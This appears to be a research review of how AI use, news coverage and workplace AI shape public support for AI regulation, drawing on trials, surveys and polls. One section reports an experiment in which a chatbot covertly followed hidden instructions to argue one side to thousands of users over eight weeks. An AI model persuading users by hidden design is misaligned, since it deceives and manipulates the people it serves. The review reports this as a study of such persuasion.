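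The comparison is weaker than simple random assignment would have given. Chandra and colleagues balanced the groups on gender, previous AI use and mental health, but the chatbot group rated AI as less helpful than the others did even before receiving the chatbot. About a quarter of the people who started dropped out. Talking to a chatbot about loneliness is also very different from getting help with office work, and it may teach people little about how AI will affect jobs or public safety.

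A year later, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) surveyed 114 of the same people again for *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*. Between June 2024 and August 2025, their average score for dependence on AI rose from 6.0 to 6.9 on a scale from 5 to 20, which is still low. On a five-point scale, their average scores fell from 3.84 to 3.65 for positive attitudes and from 3.45 to 3.17 for negative attitudes. Suh and colleagues take this to mean that both positive and negative feelings about AI had weakened while dependence grew.

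The fall in the negative score may mean that participants became more critical of AI, not less. Researchers who use this questionnaire normally reverse the answers to its negative statements, so that a lower score means a more negative view. Earlier results from the same people fit this scoring. In the group with assigned chatbots, the overall attitude score rose by 2.3%, midway between the rises of 2.1% in the positive score and 2.5% in the negative score. The overall score should not rise that much if a higher negative score meant greater hostility. Participants may therefore have become more critical of AI on both scores during a year in which they came to depend on it slightly more. On either interpretation, they became less positive about it.

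None of this shows that using AI caused the change. All participants were free to use AI throughout the year, so there was no group of non-users to compare them with. The researchers also changed their questions about how often people used AI, so it is impossible to check whether people who increased their use changed their attitudes more. Meanwhile, chatbots improved and the news about them changed. Only the comparison between the original groups might isolate an effect of use, and it shows no clear difference after a year. However, with so few people, it could not reliably detect a gap in positive attitudes smaller than about 0.3 points.

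### Switzerland before and after ChatGPT

Population surveys can show how opinion changed as AI spread, but not whether using AI caused the change. For *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,514 people in Switzerland in January and February 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and 1,488 in July and August 2023. They asked how acceptable it was for AI to make or support decisions in seven situations, and how much control people should keep.

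Acceptance fell significantly in four of the seven situations. Across all seven, the share of people who found AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23% to 30%, and the share who wanted humans alone to decide rose from 18% to 26%. The gaps widened between men and women, between people with more and less education, and between language regions.

The second Swiss survey took place at almost the same time as the British experiment, in which using ChatGPT made people more favourable to AI. The two results are compatible because few people had used ChatGPT by then. When YouGov recruited participants in Britain, 82% of the people it asked had never used it. If Switzerland was similar, and using ChatGPT raised acceptance by eight points among the other 18%, acceptance in the whole population would have risen by only about one and a half points. More widespread unease could easily have outweighed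 that. Baumann and colleagues note that the share of Swiss news articles about AI tripled during the boom, and most people probably encountered the boom more through such coverage than through chatbots.

The Swiss surveys also covered a different kind of AI. Before answering, respondents read a definition of AI as software that learns from data and makes decisions or predictions, with examples including voice assistants and self-driving cars. Someone who is happy to have ChatGPT polish their emails may still want a human to decide on their medical treatment.

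Baumann and colleagues surveyed different people each time and asked about familiarity with ChatGPT only in 2023, so they can't show whether people who took up ChatGPT changed their views differently from those who didn't. Opinion also didn't shift in every group surveyed before and after ChatGPT's launch. According to *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), local officials' expectations about AI looked much the same in 2023 as in 2022.

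### Trials with newer models

Both experiments on brief use relied on models from 2023, which could write decent emails but were far weaker than those people use now. Someone who tries AI today may see it finish work that used to take them all day, and could come away more impressed, more frightened or both. Haslberger and colleagues expect that people may see more risk to their own jobs as AI grows more powerful and companies use it more widely, and they plan to test whether self-interest then becomes more important.

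Randomised trials of access to newer models are under way, but published results on regulation are hard to find. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a 28-day trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes every day. The researchers randomised whether people typed or spoke to it, and whether they discussed personal subjects, impersonal ones or anything they liked. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. Because every participant used ChatGPT, the trial can compare the effects of different kinds of use, but it can't show how using AI compares with not using it.

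A later analysis of the same trial, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), examines whether people would turn to AI or to a human for emotional support. Participants whom the researchers told to discuss personal subjects had emotional conversations in 43% of cases, compared with about 10% for those who could talk about anything. These conversations shifted their preferences even though they had not chosen the subject. A month of assigned use can therefore change what people want from AI for themselves, but that is quite different from changing the laws they want for everyone.

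A trial measuring the effect on support for regulation would need about 530 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall like the one in Britain, from 66.6% to 58.3%. That is roughly the size of the British experiment and several times that of the five-week study. Most participants would also have to stay until the end.

A trial in Latin America may come closer to testing whether using AI changes people's views on regulation. *Estimating the Political Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* (Cao et al., 2026) is the registered plan for the trial, which assigns people different AI tools at random and tracks their attitudes, opinions and beliefs for several weeks. It began in July 2025 and is due to run until the end of December 2026. The registration lists the main outcomes only as political attitudes, behaviours and opinions, so it is unclear whether they include views on regulation.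 If every participant receives an AI tool, the trial can show whether some tools change people's politics more than others, but not how people change when they use AI for the first time.

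## Does news about AI change perceived risk and support for rules?

Reading about the dangers of AI makes people rate those dangers higher and can slightly increase their support for regulation. Reading about the benefits makes people more hopeful but has no clear effect on the rules they want. Most of this evidence comes from experiments in which people read an assigned text and answered questions minutes later. Researchers know much less about how the news people choose for themselves affects them over months or years.

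### Which dangers do news outlets report?

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, studied English-language online articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 by outlets in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They used the language model GPT-4o to identify the harms in each article and sort them into seven categories, and checked its sorting against 300 harms they had classified by hand. They counted 36,793 harms in 12,385 articles.

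The share of articles that covered misuse of AI, including disinformation and cyberattacks, ranged from 31% in the United States to 39% in Australia. Social, economic and environmental harms, such as growing inequality, ranged from 25% in Israel to 45% in South Africa. The category closest to safety regulation, which covers the failures, limitations and dangerous capabilities of AI systems, was less common. Its highest shares among the six countries were 21% in Israel and 20% in the United States. These figures overstate how much people read about catastrophe, because the category includes chatbots that fail at simple tasks as well as systems that escape human control.

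The researchers could retrieve only 31,252 of the 178,172 articles they identified, partly because of paywalls. Free websites therefore probably have more weight in these figures than in what a newspaper subscriber reads.

Counting harms also leaves out favourable coverage. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) compared the lessons about AI in 12,924 English-language news articles from North America, China, India and the Middle East, and found a cautionary bias in the North American ones. However, Chinese outlets that publish in English write largely for foreigners, so the comparison may reveal little about what people in China read. The choice of outlets can matter as much as the region. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), an earlier study of six world regions, centre-left outlets made up 62.5% of the European sample, while centre-right outlets made up 72%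 of the Middle Eastern sample.

In the United States, left-leaning and right-leaning outlets stress different harms. Allaham and colleagues found social, economic and environmental harms in 37% of articles from left-leaning outlets and 26% of those from right-leaning ones. Right-leaning outlets wrote more about misuse (43% against 36%) and about discrimination and toxic content (36% against 25%).

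The same category can also contain very different stories. In coverage of discrimination, right-leaning outlets complained that Google's Gemini had depicted America's founding fathers as people of colour, while left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour. On safety, right-leaning outlets wrote about human extinction and loss of control, while left-leaning outlets wrote about chatbots with weak safeguards. These examples show how two readers could both conclude that AI needs rules but want nearly opposite ones. The researchers chose them as illustrations and did not count how common each type of story was.

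A study by Yi, Goenka and Pandelaere, described in Norman's *How certain media talk about AI* (2023) and Defense One's *AI has a political problem* (2023), found that left-leaning outlets were also more sceptical of AI overall. But *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) found that Republicans supported AI less than Democrats did in 2020, and that the gap widened over the following six months. If people simply absorbed the tone of their news, Republicans should have supported AI more. The two studies cover different years, so this is not a clean test, but it is a reason not to infer people's opinions from the content of their news.

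### Do warnings about extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics argue that talk of human extinction draws attention away from the harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. If they are right, news about extinction risk could increase support for rules to prevent future disasters while reducing support for rules on current uses of AI, such as hiring software.

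Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three survey experiments in 2024 with 9,300 people in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Each group read five headlines with short opening texts about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits, except for a control group that read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the topic would differ between groups.

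The headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, and in the first experiment they raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause such harms by 0.18 points.

The second experiment produced the main evidence of distraction. People who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference just missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. The third and largest experiment did not replicate this drop. Ratings in that experiment were an estimated 0.11 points higher, and the estimate was precise enough to make a drop of more than about 0.2 points unlikely.

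This is good evidence that people can worry about both kinds of risk at once. It is weaker evidence about which risk they would put first, because a respondent can raise one rating without lowering another, while a parliament with time for only one AI bill has to choose. Rankings would test priorities more directly. Hoes and Gilardi asked for them in their first two experiments but base their conclusion on the ratings.

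Respondents rated present harms as more likely than catastrophes but about equally serious if they happened. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says that respondents were "much more worried about present risks". That description fits their likelihood ratings better than their severity ratings.

Hoes and Gilardi also collected data that could help test whether news about catastrophe raises support for regulation. They asked some participants to sign a petition for responsible AI development, and in the second experiment they measured support for AI policies. Their article reports neither result, but they have made the data public, so other researchers could analyze it.

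### Beliefs change more than views on regulation

Two other experiments do report views on regulation. In one, conducted in May 2024 and published in *Science Communication* in 2025, researchers gave some American adults a mock news article of about 400 words on how AI could improve health care, jobs, public safety and education. Others read an article of similar length about the risks in the same areas, and a control group read only a definition of AI. Everyone then rated AI's likely effects and the importance of federal regulation on seven-point scales.

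Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) ran the other experiment, reported in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, with 2,142 Americans. Some read a short text about how AI could save energy, others read one about how much electricity it consumes, and a control group read neither. The researchers then asked how likely people were to support stricter environmental regulation of AI companies.

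The table shows how much each text changed people's answers compared with the control group. The two experiments used different scales, so the table gives each change as a percentage of the scale's full length.

| Text | Belief that AI's effects will be good | Support for regulation |
|---|---|---|
| *Science Communication*: risks of AI | −13 | +3.5 |
| *Science Communication*: benefits of AI | +7 | No clear change |
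| Brodeur and colleagues: environmental costs | −15 | +2.7 |
| Brodeur and colleagues: environmental benefits | +10 | −2.1 (may be chance) |

In both experiments, the negative text changed people's expectations of AI about four or five times as much as their support for regulation. One reason may be that support was already high. On a scale from −100 to 100, the control group in the environmental experiment averaged 42, and people who already strongly favour regulation can't move much higher. Another may be that the questions about AI's effects closely matched what the texts said. Someone who has just read that AI uses as much electricity as some countries will readily say that it harms the environment, but deciding that the state should step in requires further reasoning.

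The evidence that positive news lowers support for regulation is weak. Brodeur and colleagues state in their abstract that it does, but if their positive text had no effect, chance alone would produce a fall at least that large about 7% of the time. The equivalent figure for the rise in support after the negative text is just under 3%. Both figures come from one-sided tests, which count only changes in the predicted direction. This was a reasonable choice because the researchers had registered their predictions in advance, but two-sided tests would double both figures, and neither would then be below the usual 5% threshold.

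The *Science Communication* result on the negative article is statistically firmer, but the groups it compares were screened differently. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the article page, while the control group had no article and so wasn't screened this way. The remaining readers may therefore have been more patient, or more interested in public affairs, than the control group. This probably doesn't explain the whole result, since readers of the positive article were screened the same way and did not become clearly more supportive of regulation.

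Shorter messages seem to have less effect. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, another survey experiment, published in *Science Communication*, a single sentence presenting AI as progress led to more support for the technology than one presenting it as a danger. Of those who read the hopeful sentence, 59% supported developing AI, compared with 55% of those who read the warning and 58% of those who read neither.

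Negative news about one aspect of AI can also affect people's views of the rest. Participants who read about AI's electricity use rated AI's likely effect on humanity about 10 points lower on the 200-point scale. Similarly, participants in the experiments by Manoli and colleagues judged all AIs by the bad behaviour of one. The positive text had no comparable effect, but it was mainly about saving energy in buildings, while the negative one was about AI in general. The difference therefore doesn't prove that bad news affects people's wider views of AI more easily than good news does. Whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message made almost no difference.

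People who read about AI's electricity use also said they would use AI less. If they did, some of the difference in outlook between users and non-users would come from the news.

### Warnings can reduce confidence in safety testing

Support for environmental rules, or for federal regulation in general, is only loosely related to support for AI safety rules. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked how far testing can prevent AI from causing harm, which is more closely related. Between January and May 2026, 97 Americans in their study read excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks, one of which compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, they viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. They were no more inclined to hold developers responsible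 for harm, and it was unclear whether they became more worried about losing control of AI.

Losing confidence in testing could make people want either more regulation or less. Someone who doubts that tests can catch a dangerous system may want the state to ban such systems, or may dismiss a law requiring tests as useless. Hou and colleagues did not ask about regulation, so their study can't show which reaction is more common.

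The finding on testing is also less certain than the one on society. Participants answered the same question about society before and after reading, but they answered different questions about testing, and everyone got the same set first. If people tend to answer the second set more doubtfully, confidence would seem to fall even if nobody had changed their mind. The other 718 participants, who read neutral explanations of AI, could have served as a comparison, but the researchers compared the people who read the warnings only with their own earlier answers.

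Hou and colleagues found that describing AI in human terms, for example by saying that models "think", made little difference among those 718 people. For a journalist who worries about misleading readers, the choice of story probably matters more than whether the wording makes AI sound human, at least in the short run.

### When people choose their own news

Participants in an experiment have to read articles they might never have clicked on, but outside the laboratory, people who see a warning about AI often already agree with it.

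*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) covers 89 people who answered questions before and after an event at Harvard in March 2026. At the event, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote on the danger of superhuman AI. Beforehand, 93% of the respondents agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and afterwards 96% did. In a 2023 poll, 70% of American voters agreed. Some of the 23-point gap between the audience and the voters may reflect three years of progress in AI, but the gap is far larger than the three-point change during the event.

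The audience's average estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction or permanently disempower humanity rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Newcomers' estimates changed most: of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the argument, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. The experts' result fits *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), in which AI experts who read articles on AI safety changed their views only slightly.

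There was no control group, and people who have just heard a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. But if newcomers are the easiest to persuade, warnings about AI will often not reach the people they would affect most, because people with no interest in AI are unlikely to attend a lecture on it.

Surveys can measure people's ordinary news habits without assigning them anything to read, but selection is again a problem. Brewer and colleagues interviewed 1,205 American adults in March 2020 and again about six months later. They measured support for AI with questions on developing it, funding research and banning it. After adjustment for initial attitudes, party, education and other factors, people who followed technology news almost every day became more supportive than those who rarely did, by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale. Watching science fiction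 made no difference on average.

The researchers think the tone of the coverage explains this. During those months, 55% of the coverage presented AI as progress and 33% presented it as a danger, so regular readers mostly saw positive stories. If attitudes follow the more common message, the same reading habit could now reduce support for AI in North America, where Piper and Pearman found the cautionary bias. But people who are warming to a technology may also seek out news about it, and adjusting for their initial attitudes does not fully rule that out.

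News habits are also hard to separate from AI use, because people who often read digital news are more likely to use AI, according to the University of South Carolina's *AI Assistants Are Rewriting Communication, Trust, and Work*.

The effect of news may depend on politics too. *In AI We Trust* (2023) reports that the link between Americans' media diets and their trust in the people and institutions managing AI differs between liberals and conservatives. If news raises trust in one group and lowers it in the other, a population average could hide both effects.

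Li, Zheng and Xu (2025), in *Ingredients of "a confusing cocktail"*, surveyed 981 American adults and found that trust predicted opinions of AI best, followed by how people cope with the threat they see in AI, then media use, then knowledge. That ranking could understate the influence of news. If someone reads about a scandal at an AI company and stops trusting the company, a statistical model may attribute their new opinion to distrust even though the story changed their mind.

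Outside experiments, people also see competing messages. Neither Brodeur and colleagues nor the *Science Communication* researchers had a group that read both sides. If effects simply added up, someone who read both *Science Communication* articles would still end up expecting less of AI, because the warning lowered expectations twice as much as the promise raised them. But readers may discount both articles once they see them disagree. *Artists or art thieves?* (Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues, 2024) included competing tweets about AI image generators, which is closer to a real social media feed. Its subject was art, however, and people may weigh arguments about safety laws differently.

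### How long do the effects last?

All the framing experiments described here measured opinions in the same session as the reading, so they can't show whether those opinions lasted.

An experiment about social media rather than AI suggests how quickly such effects can fade. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes a chatbot that followed hidden instructions whenever social media came up in its conversations with 4,423 people. The chatbot argued to some people that social media is good for mental health and gave others a balanced account. While the instructions were active, the two groups' attitudes differed by 0.17 standard deviations, a small gap relative to the usual spread of opinion. Three weeks after the researchers removed the instructions, the gap was 0.10. After nine weeks it was 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero.

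For most of that period, people who had heard the one-sided case remained less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful, and this belief lasted longer than their general attitude. News about AI might have a similar effect, where readers stop feeling alarmed but still remember that many scientists are worried.

If the effect of the negative article in the *Science Communication* study faded at the same rate, the increase in support for regulation would shrink from 0.21 points on the seven-point scale to about 0.04 after nine weeks. This is only a rough guide, because a chatbot's asides differ from a news article and the subjects differ too. Repeated exposure could also matter, since someone who reads a new warning every week may not lose the effect of one before reading the next, or may stop paying attention.

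### Can real incidents and films change opinion?

Surveys before and after a serious AI accident or a hit film would test the effect of news under realistic conditions, where people see repeated and competing messages and can ignore them. Few such studies exist. Baumann and colleagues surveyed people in Switzerland before and after ChatGPT's launch, but the surveys were about 18 months apart. People encountered new AI products as well as news in that time, so a change in their views can't be attributed to news alone.

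*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) credits *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, and *An Inconvenient Truth*, a 2006 documentary about climate change, with drawing attention to their subjects and mobilising the public. A film about AI might do the same, but viewers of *The Day After* did not need persuading that the danger was real, because nuclear weapons had already destroyed two cities.

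Campaigners can reach large audiences with online videos about AI risk by paying YouTube creators. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that all the videos on the campaign group ControlAI's own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with a YouTube creator drew 1.6 million, and an episode of the science show SciShow that the group sponsored drew 1.8 million. View counts don't measure whether any viewers changed their minds.

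Daily surveys offer a better test. People interviewed the day before a disaster caused by an AI system should be similar to those interviewed the day after, except for what they have heard about it. *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2024) describes an automated survey of this kind. By the end of May 2026, the survey had produced 766 daily estimates of American adults' support for developing AI.

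With 8,551 respondents, that is about 11 people a day. Pooling the two weeks before an incident and the two weeks after would give about 156 people on each side. On a yes-or-no question, support would then have to change by about 11 percentage points to stand out from chance. If only a fifth of the public noticed the incident, more than half of those who noticed would have to change their minds. Respondents were asked about developing AI, so even a clear fall in support would not show whether they wanted new rules.

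## What happens when AI is imposed at work?

Warning people that AI will take jobs makes them somewhat more likely to want the government to act, at least for a while. It is much less clear whether being forced to use AI has a similar effect, partly because surveys tend not to separate being required to use AI at work, being managed by software, and fearing replacement by AI. A worker can experience one of these without the others. For example, a claims clerk who has to draft letters with a chatbot may feel secure in her job, and a warehouse packer whose shifts are set by a program may never use a chatbot.

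### How many workers have AI imposed on them?

Most people who use AI at work do so at least partly by choice. For its *Groundwork Collaborative Survey* (2026), the polling firm Ipsos interviewed 1,533 Americans in June who either had a job or were loosely attached to the workforce, using a panel it recruits from randomly chosen addresses. Of the 1,309 with a job, 39% used AI at work at least a few times a month. Among these users, 51% said they used it only or mostly by choice, 14% said they did so only or mostly because their employer required it, and 34% said it was a mix of both. So about 5% of employed Americans regularly use AI at work mainly because they must, and about 19% do so at least partly for that reason.

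The Rutgers figure for required use, 31% of employed adults, is much higher than the Ipsos figure. Ipsos did not ask the 23% of employed people who rarely use AI at work, and some of them may be ignoring a requirement or doing the minimum to meet it. But about half of them would have to be required to use AI to close the gap. The Rutgers sample also came from quotas rather than random selection, so the Ipsos figure is probably the better guide to regular use.

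Workers are more often pressured to use AI than required to. NationofChange's *Two-thirds of US workers expect AI to make their jobs worse* (2026) reports on a spring survey of 5,875 American workers by the Society for Human Resource Management. Among entry-level and early-career respondents, 45% felt pressure to use AI. In Britain, the polling firm Opinium surveyed 2,000 people, including 1,215 workers, in April for King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026). A quarter of the workers said their employer encouraged them to use AI, 17% said it discouraged them, and 42% had received no clear guidance.

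Companies can also adopt AI without making everyone use it. In an August 2026 Gallup survey, which also used a randomly recruited panel, 49% of American employees said their organisation had integrated AI, but only 32% said they used it at work at least a few times a week.

More people are managed by software than are required to use AI, though the figures depend heavily on the definition. *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), a report by Eurofound, the European Union's agency for working conditions, uses interviews from 2024. Among EU employees, 19% said a computer program monitored their performance, 18% said one allocated their tasks, and 10% said one set their working hours. Eurofound's *Prevalence of algorithmic management in the EU by sector* (2026) describes the underlying survey as probability-based and face-to-face, with over 36,600 interviews in 35 countries.

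The European Commission's Joint Research Centre obtained a similar figure for tasks but a much higher one for hours. Its *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025), which draws on a representative survey in every member state, reports that 21% of workers had their tasks allocated automatically and 24% had their schedules set that way. Workers could easily interpret the question in different ways. If a manager enters everyone's availability and a program produces the rota, one employee might say that the program sets her hours and another that the manager does.

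The practice seems at least as common in the United States. Equitable Growth, a Washington research organisation, commissioned a nationally representative survey of nearly 1,300 American workers (Equitable Growth, 2024). In that survey, 40% of workers got their schedules or assignments at least partly from automated tools, and 69% were under some form of electronic monitoring (Equitable Growth, 2026). OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces*, based on a survey of employers in six rich countries, reports that software for evaluating workers was very common only in the United States.

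Many of these people may not think of the software as AI, and often it isn't. The Joint Research Centre's definition covers any programmed procedure that coordinates work, whether or not it uses AI, and the most common form of monitoring it reports is an automatic record of working hours. A packer who resents the program that times his breaks might therefore want stricter labour law without connecting his experience to AI regulation.

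Fear of replacement is harder to measure because the results depend on whether people are asked what they expect or what they worry about. Only 6% of employed people in the Ipsos survey chose "AI will replace my job" from a list of five possible effects. LatestLY's *AI Adoption in American Workplaces Increases Amid Growing Concerns Over Job Displacement* (2026) reports a February Gallup survey in which about 18% thought it likely that technology would eliminate their job within five years, up from 15% in 2025. In the King's College London survey, 38% of workers were worried about AI replacing them (45% of graduates and 34% of other workers).

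Actual replacement is rarer than worry about it, but it does happen. In July 2026, one in five employed Americans said that AI now did all or almost all of some task that they or their team used to give to a colleague or contractor, according to Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI* (2026). Losing a task doesn't necessarily mean losing a job, but among the British employers in the King's College London survey that used AI, 22% said they had made roles redundant or reduced hiring because of it.

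### How wording affects the worker polls

The most quoted finding from the Ipsos survey is that two-thirds of workers expect AI to make work worse. The Groundwork Collaborative, a progressive economic policy organisation, sponsored the poll. Respondents chose between two statements about workplaces in the American economy. 30% chose the statement that AI improves the worker experience by freeing up time from repetitive tasks and helping with harder ones, while 67% chose the statement that AI makes it worse "by eliminating jobs and putting greater pressure on workers".

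Each statement combines a judgment with two reasons for it. None of the answers fits a nurse who expects AI to reduce her paperwork but eliminate some of her colleagues' jobs. The question is also about the economy, not the respondent's own job, but Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that two-thirds of workers expected their own lives at work to get harder. When Ipsos asked people with jobs about their own work, 30% thought AI would replace or worsen their job, 34% thought it would improve it, and 34% expected no effect.

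Ipsos' *American workers assess AI impact* (2026) found that this pessimism about the economy was much the same across income and education groups. Yet about half of workers earning $100,000 or more used AI at work at least a few times a month, compared with a quarter or fewer of those earning under $50,000. If workers formed their view of AI in the economy mainly by using it at work, groups with such different experience should disagree more. Workers may instead have formed it from the news, from conversations, or from what they already thought of employers.

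An even higher figure comes from the AFL-CIO, America's main federation of trade unions, which commissioned a poll from David Binder Research in April 2026. The AFL-CIO's *New Polling* reports that more than 90% of working people favour protections for jobs and privacy from AI. The most popular protection, supported by 95%, would "require a human to be the final decision-maker" on any issue affecting individual workers and their employment, according to People's World's *Voters trust unions over corporations to deal with AI*. The AFL-CIO calls the respondents working people, but People's World describes them as 1,164 registered voters, including an oversample of 364 union members.

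The AFL-CIO drew the questions from its own list of principles, and as People's World words them, they describe protections without mentioning any drawbacks. Few people will tell an interviewer that a machine should have the final say over someone's dismissal. The second most popular item, at 94%, was to "fight back against misinformation", which is also hard to oppose. Figures this high show that almost nobody objects to the principles, but they are weak evidence of how many people would still want a law that delayed hiring decisions or raised prices.

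The figure was different in another poll from the same sponsor. The School Leader's *Voters Demand AI Guardrails and Trust Labor to Lead* reports that in a survey of voters by the AFL-CIO and Data for Progress, 79% agreed with an item on human oversight and 85% agreed that workers must know if AI is monitoring them. In the Binder poll, 94% agreed with a similar statement about monitoring. The samples and wording both differ, so the gaps don't measure the effect of wording alone.

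The AFL-CIO also contrasts that 94% with the 7% of workers who say their employer has disclosed how or when it uses AI to monitor them. 70% say their employer has not. Some of those employers presumably monitor workers with AI without telling them, but others may not use AI for monitoring and so have nothing to disclose.

King's College London asked respondents to choose between two goals and told them the downside of each. It put the same choices to 506 senior decision-makers in British businesses with more than ten employees. The table shows the percentage who chose each goal, and the rest said they didn't know.

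| Proposal and its stated cost | Workers for | Workers against | Employers for | Employers against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate AI companies closely, even if innovation slows | 65 | 16 | 66 | 29 |
| Protect jobs and conditions, even if growth is weaker | 52 | 25 | 48 | 47 |
| Tax companies that replace workers with AI, even if adoption slows | 53 | 24 | 49 | 43 |

Workers still favour all three proposals by at least two to one, but support is far below 95%. The comparison is between different countries, Britain and the United States, and different proposals, so it only roughly indicates how support changes when a question mentions costs.

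The employers are almost evenly divided on protecting jobs, as self-interest would predict, yet they are as likely as workers to want AI companies closely regulated. The share among the general public is nearly the same, at 66%. A person's position at work therefore seems more closely related to their views on job protection than to their views on regulating AI developers. The employers are more likely to oppose regulation, though, because fewer of them say they don't know.

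### Do threats to jobs change the policies people want?

Polls alone can't show whether fear for jobs causes support for regulation. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues ran the largest experiment on this question, reported in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026). In October and November 2024, they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read a fictitious politician's statement that predicted automation and AI would destroy jobs and worsen working conditions, and promised to protect workers. Others read an optimistic statement that promised to promote the technology, or a balanced one that promised to promote it and protect workers. A control group read no statement.

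In the control group, 64% said politicians should intervene on automation and AI. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. People who read the pessimistic statement were also 12 percentage points more likely to mention job losses when explaining their answer. The results were similar in all three countries, despite their very different labour laws.

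Each statement contained both a forecast and a promise, so this does not test the effect of threat alone. Respondents might have said that politicians should intervene because a politician's promise to protect workers appealed to them, not because the forecast frightened them. Respondents also had to answer questions about the statement correctly before they could continue, which ensured they understood it. Voters who half-listen to a speech would probably react less.

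Battiston and colleagues then asked about nine policies to promote technology, restrain it or compensate people for its effects. Here the pessimistic statement had a much weaker effect. All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for constraints on big technology companies, for redistribution and for education. If a promise of new jobs raises support for regulation as much as a warning of lost ones, fear can't be the cause. Perhaps reading anything about the subject makes people more inclined to support policies on it. The clearest differences were on narrower measures. Readers of the pessimistic statement were more likely than readers of the optimistic one to want a tax on robots, and the optimistic and balanced statements each raised support for innovation tax credits by more than three points.

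The statements did not make people more worried about their own jobs, so Battiston and colleagues think that concern for society as a whole, rather than self-interest, explains the demand for intervention. Haslberger and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about people who had used ChatGPT. This interpretation is reasonable, but a politician's remarks about the whole economy were unlikely to tell individual workers much about their own prospects. When Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the respondents again a couple of months later, they found no remaining difference between the groups in support for intervention or for any specific policy.

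Heinrich and Witko (2025), in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, tested the role of self-interest by varying whose work was described as under threat. They gave people information about technology's effects either on routine, repetitive work or on white-collar, cognitive work, and gave a comparison group a placebo. They expected the information to increase support for regulation, especially among people who did the kind of work it described. The average response was modest, but people who knew more about technology responded strongly and in the expected way.

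It makes sense that knowledge would matter, since an accountant has to understand roughly what AI can do before she sees that news about "cognitive tasks" applies to her. But the researchers did not randomise knowledge, and knowledgeable people may differ in other ways, such as reading the text more carefully. Battiston and colleagues, with a much larger sample, found no significant difference in responses between people who knew more and less about AI. The statements in that study spelled out the consequences for workers, which may have left less for readers to work out.

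A more personal demonstration may have a clearer effect. Battiston and colleagues describe an experiment by Anelli et al. in which workers watched videos of a language model performing the most common core task in their occupation. The videos affected support for regulating AI and taxing automation but not for ordinary redistribution. Earlier experiments with warnings had mixed results. Gallego and others found that warnings raised support for slowing technology down, while Zhang found that they changed people's beliefs but not their policy views.

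Together, these experiments suggest that people who see technology as a threat are more inclined to restrain it than to ask for compensation. The British experiment on voluntary use found nearly the opposite. People who did office tasks with ChatGPT wanted fewer limits on AI and more training for workers. The same person could have both reactions. An accountant might find a chatbot helpful when it tidies up an email, then see it as a competitor after watching it complete a tax return unaided.

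Wanting restraint doesn't necessarily affect how people vote. Battiston and colleagues cite Borwein et al., who found that automation and AI do less than offshoring to increase support for candidates who promise to protect workers.

### Does being forced to use AI make a difference?

People tend to fear a risk more when someone else imposes it on them, so workers who have to use AI might want stricter rules than workers who choose to. None of the surveys described here reports how the two groups' views on regulation compare. Ipsos asked why people used AI at work but released no question on regulation. King's College London asked workers about both encouragement from their employer and regulation, but it reports the regulation answers only for workers as a whole. The Rutgers survey also covered both subjects, so its data could provide a first test.

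Small samples are one obstacle. Of the regular AI users in the Ipsos survey, only about 70 used it mainly because their employer required it, compared with about 260 who used it mainly by choice. Even if Ipsos had asked both groups about regulation, their answers would have had to differ by about 13 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. To have a good chance of detecting an eight-point difference, researchers would need roughly 530 people who use AI mainly because they must. At the rate Ipsos found, that means interviewing nearly 10,000 employed people. Gallup (2026) surveyed 23,717 American employees in February, enough to include about 1,300 such people at the same rate.

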